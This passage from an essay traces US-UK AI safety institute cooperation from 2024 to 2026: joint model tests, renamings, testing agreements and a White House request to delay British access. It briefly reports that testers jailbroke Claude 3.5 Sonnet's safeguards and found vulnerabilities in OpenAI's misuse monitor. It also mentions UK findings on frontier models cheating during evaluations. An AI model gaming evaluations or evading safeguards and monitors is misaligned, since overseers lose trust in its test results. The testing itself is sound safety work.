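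Only the US AISI published biology results. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of the questions. With access to software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on questions about those sequences. The UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models and gave no reason, though security is the obvious explanation.

The institutes also tried to break Sonnet's safeguards. The US institute used publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and got past the safeguards in most cases. The UK institute added its own methods and could routinely get past them. The institutes published no such test of o1, and the version they received did not have all the protections OpenAI planned for the public version.

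The two institutes warned in both reports that the results did not indicate whether a model was safe or appropriate to release. They had limited time with each model, and the version of o1 they received had trouble using tools, which they had to work around. Nothing in either report suggests that a bad result would have delayed a release.

### How much of the memorandum they carried out

The technical details in the reports are better evidence of cooperation than the label "joint". By December 2024, the US AISI had rebuilt its cybersecurity benchmark for the o1 tests to run on Inspect, a free evaluation framework written by the UK AISI. It had also related its tasks to a British classification of cyber skills. The memorandum had promised shared methods and infrastructure of this kind.

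The Americans contributed expertise from federal agencies that the UK AISI could not have called on by itself. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the o1 cyber tests and judged how realistic the tasks were, while two other federal bodies helped with biology.

The institutes kept their promise to test a public model in November 2024, when they and Singapore's institute led an exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1. They had already done something harder in the Sonnet test, which required a company to trust both governments with an unreleased product. It is doubtful that any staff exchanges have taken place, since neither government has publicised one and both were still promising to exchange talent in a new agreement in September 2025.

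### Access after 2024

Companies later gave the testers much more access. CyberScoop reported that in September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described about a year of work with both institutes, which had found previously unknown weaknesses in the companies' models. The British body, by then called the AI Security Institute, said that the companies had provided tools and details of safeguards that they did not make public.

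OpenAI's cooperation went furthest. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it gave the British testers versions of its models that would help with any request, and let them read the reasoning of the system that monitored the models for misuse. The testers found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. The British government had suggested this kind of access in October 2023, and OpenAI was providing it two years later.

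It is harder to tell how many models the UK AISI received. Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in October 2025 that the institute had tested more than 30 models since its foundation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Three months later an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all provided their newest models before release. Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security reasons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Without a list of refusals, outsiders cannot work out how often companies declined to provide a model.

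So the companies delivered more depth than they had promised in 2023, but access remained a favour.

### Who led the network of institutes

In April 2024, Donelan told TIME that the United States and Britain would be "the real driving force" in a future network of institutes, and Raimondo spoke of a global network built from partnerships like theirs.

Britain and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, where governments agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes. The United States became its first chair and hosted the opening meeting in San Francisco that November, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. In December 2025, members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The AI Security Institute presented the change as a sign of the members' commitment to rigorous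 evidence. The new name omitted the word "safety", which presumably made it easier for the United States to stay.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on good practice in evaluation. Coordinating such meetings is the modest kind of leadership Sunak had sought, and Britain has kept that role under two Labour prime ministers.

### Paris and the new names

By February 2025, both countries had replaced the governments that signed the memorandum. At a summit in Paris that month, both countries refused to sign the closing declaration, which called for "open, inclusive and ethical AI", according to Computing's *IT Essentials*.

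Their reasons for not signing the declaration were nearly opposite. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and criticised Europe's rules. A British spokesman said the government agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Downing Street also said it did not know the American reasons. If that was true, the two governments did not coordinate their refusals. But Downing Street had a motive to say this whether or not it was true, because few British governments want to look as though they are following Washington.

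Three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on freedom of speech. In June 2025, the American Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave it similar technical priorities but also wanted it to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation and secure American dominance of international standards.

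Both governments thus stopped favouring the broad definition of AI safety that Harris had argued for in London. Lutnick's instructions were openly competitive, unlike any of the American documents of November 2023.

Even so, the two governments promised more cooperation that September, during Trump's state visit to Britain. Their Technology Prosperity Deal was another memorandum of understanding, covering AI, nuclear power and quantum computing. Under it, the institutes were to work together on measurement and standards, develop a better understanding of advanced models, and exchange talent. American officials suspended work on the deal in December over unrelated trade disputes, but the institutes went on working together.

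### What each institute contributes now

CAISI has become a testing body in its own right after a shaky start under Trump. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that one director, a former Anthropic employee, left after four days, reportedly pushed out by officials. In May 2026, his successor announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on still-unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and experts from other federal agencies take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

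Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes on the same day, and they suggest a rough division of labour. With CAISI, the company would develop shared datasets and repeatable methods for provoking failures in AI systems. With the UK AISI, it would study dangerous capabilities, the strength of safeguards, and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations (Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*). The last subject is closer to Harris's concerns than the British institute's new name suggests.

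Britain still spends more on its institute than the United States does. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, put the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at about £66 million and that of its American counterpart at $10 million. In July 2026, the UK AISI published findings on how frontier models cheat during evaluations, and early lessons from red-teaming the monitors that frontier AI companies use internally.

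The institutes still test models together. In 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models, according to the AI Security Institute. Cooperation was easy in this case because Kimi K3's developer had released the weights, so no American company had a secret to protect, and both governments wanted to know how far Chinese AI had advanced.

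### The White House request of September 2026

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official explained that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

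Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. Henry de Zoete, the UK AISI's director, acknowledged this in a letter to MPs but pointed out that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The official's claim about "every" model is compatible with that if the Americans had tested Astra first. In that case, Washington was asking to test models first, and Britain was losing time more than access. A delay can still defeat the purpose of pre-release testing if the company releases the model before Britain can test it.

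The dispute eased within weeks. Narayan announced in October that the institute was working with the American government and evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the only one he named. He also said of Britain's position that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported.

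In July, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's models as a warning about British dependence, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* reported that the committee wanted realistic plans for national capabilities in AI and other key technologies. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praised the institute as highly effective but said its early-access model was under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill.

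Britain has meanwhile carried out the 2024 promise to work with other countries. Its institute signed a memorandum with Australia's in May 2026 (ADS Group, *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*, 2026) and renewed its partnership with Canada's in October, with plans for coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). These agreements cannot replace American cooperation, because neither Australia nor Canada has a developer to rival OpenAI or Anthropic.

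### What the later record can show about 2023

The events of 2024 are relevant to 2023 because most of the same people were still in office. Raimondo kept her Bletchley Park promise of a partnership in five months, and the institutes had tested an unreleased model together within a year of the summit. The promise therefore seems to have been more than a courtesy. But keeping it does not prove that the Americans had been indifferent to credit in November 2023, because the US AISI also had practical reasons to work with the British. It had little money and few testers, whatever anyone had felt about the timing of Harris's speech.

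Later events are much weaker evidence. Biden, Harris, Raimondo, Sunak and Donelan had all left office by the end of January 2025. The September 2026 request came from a different president's staff, who were worried about models that could break into computer systems, so it does not show what Biden's advisers wanted three years earlier.

The request is also useful as an example of an American government deliberately putting itself ahead of Britain, by asking companies to hold models back. Biden's officials could have tried the same, since most of the developers were American then too, but no report has emerged that they did. They supported the testing statement of 2 November, and in June 2024 the British tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to Washington. The Americans gave up little through this restraint at a time when they could barely run such tests themselves.
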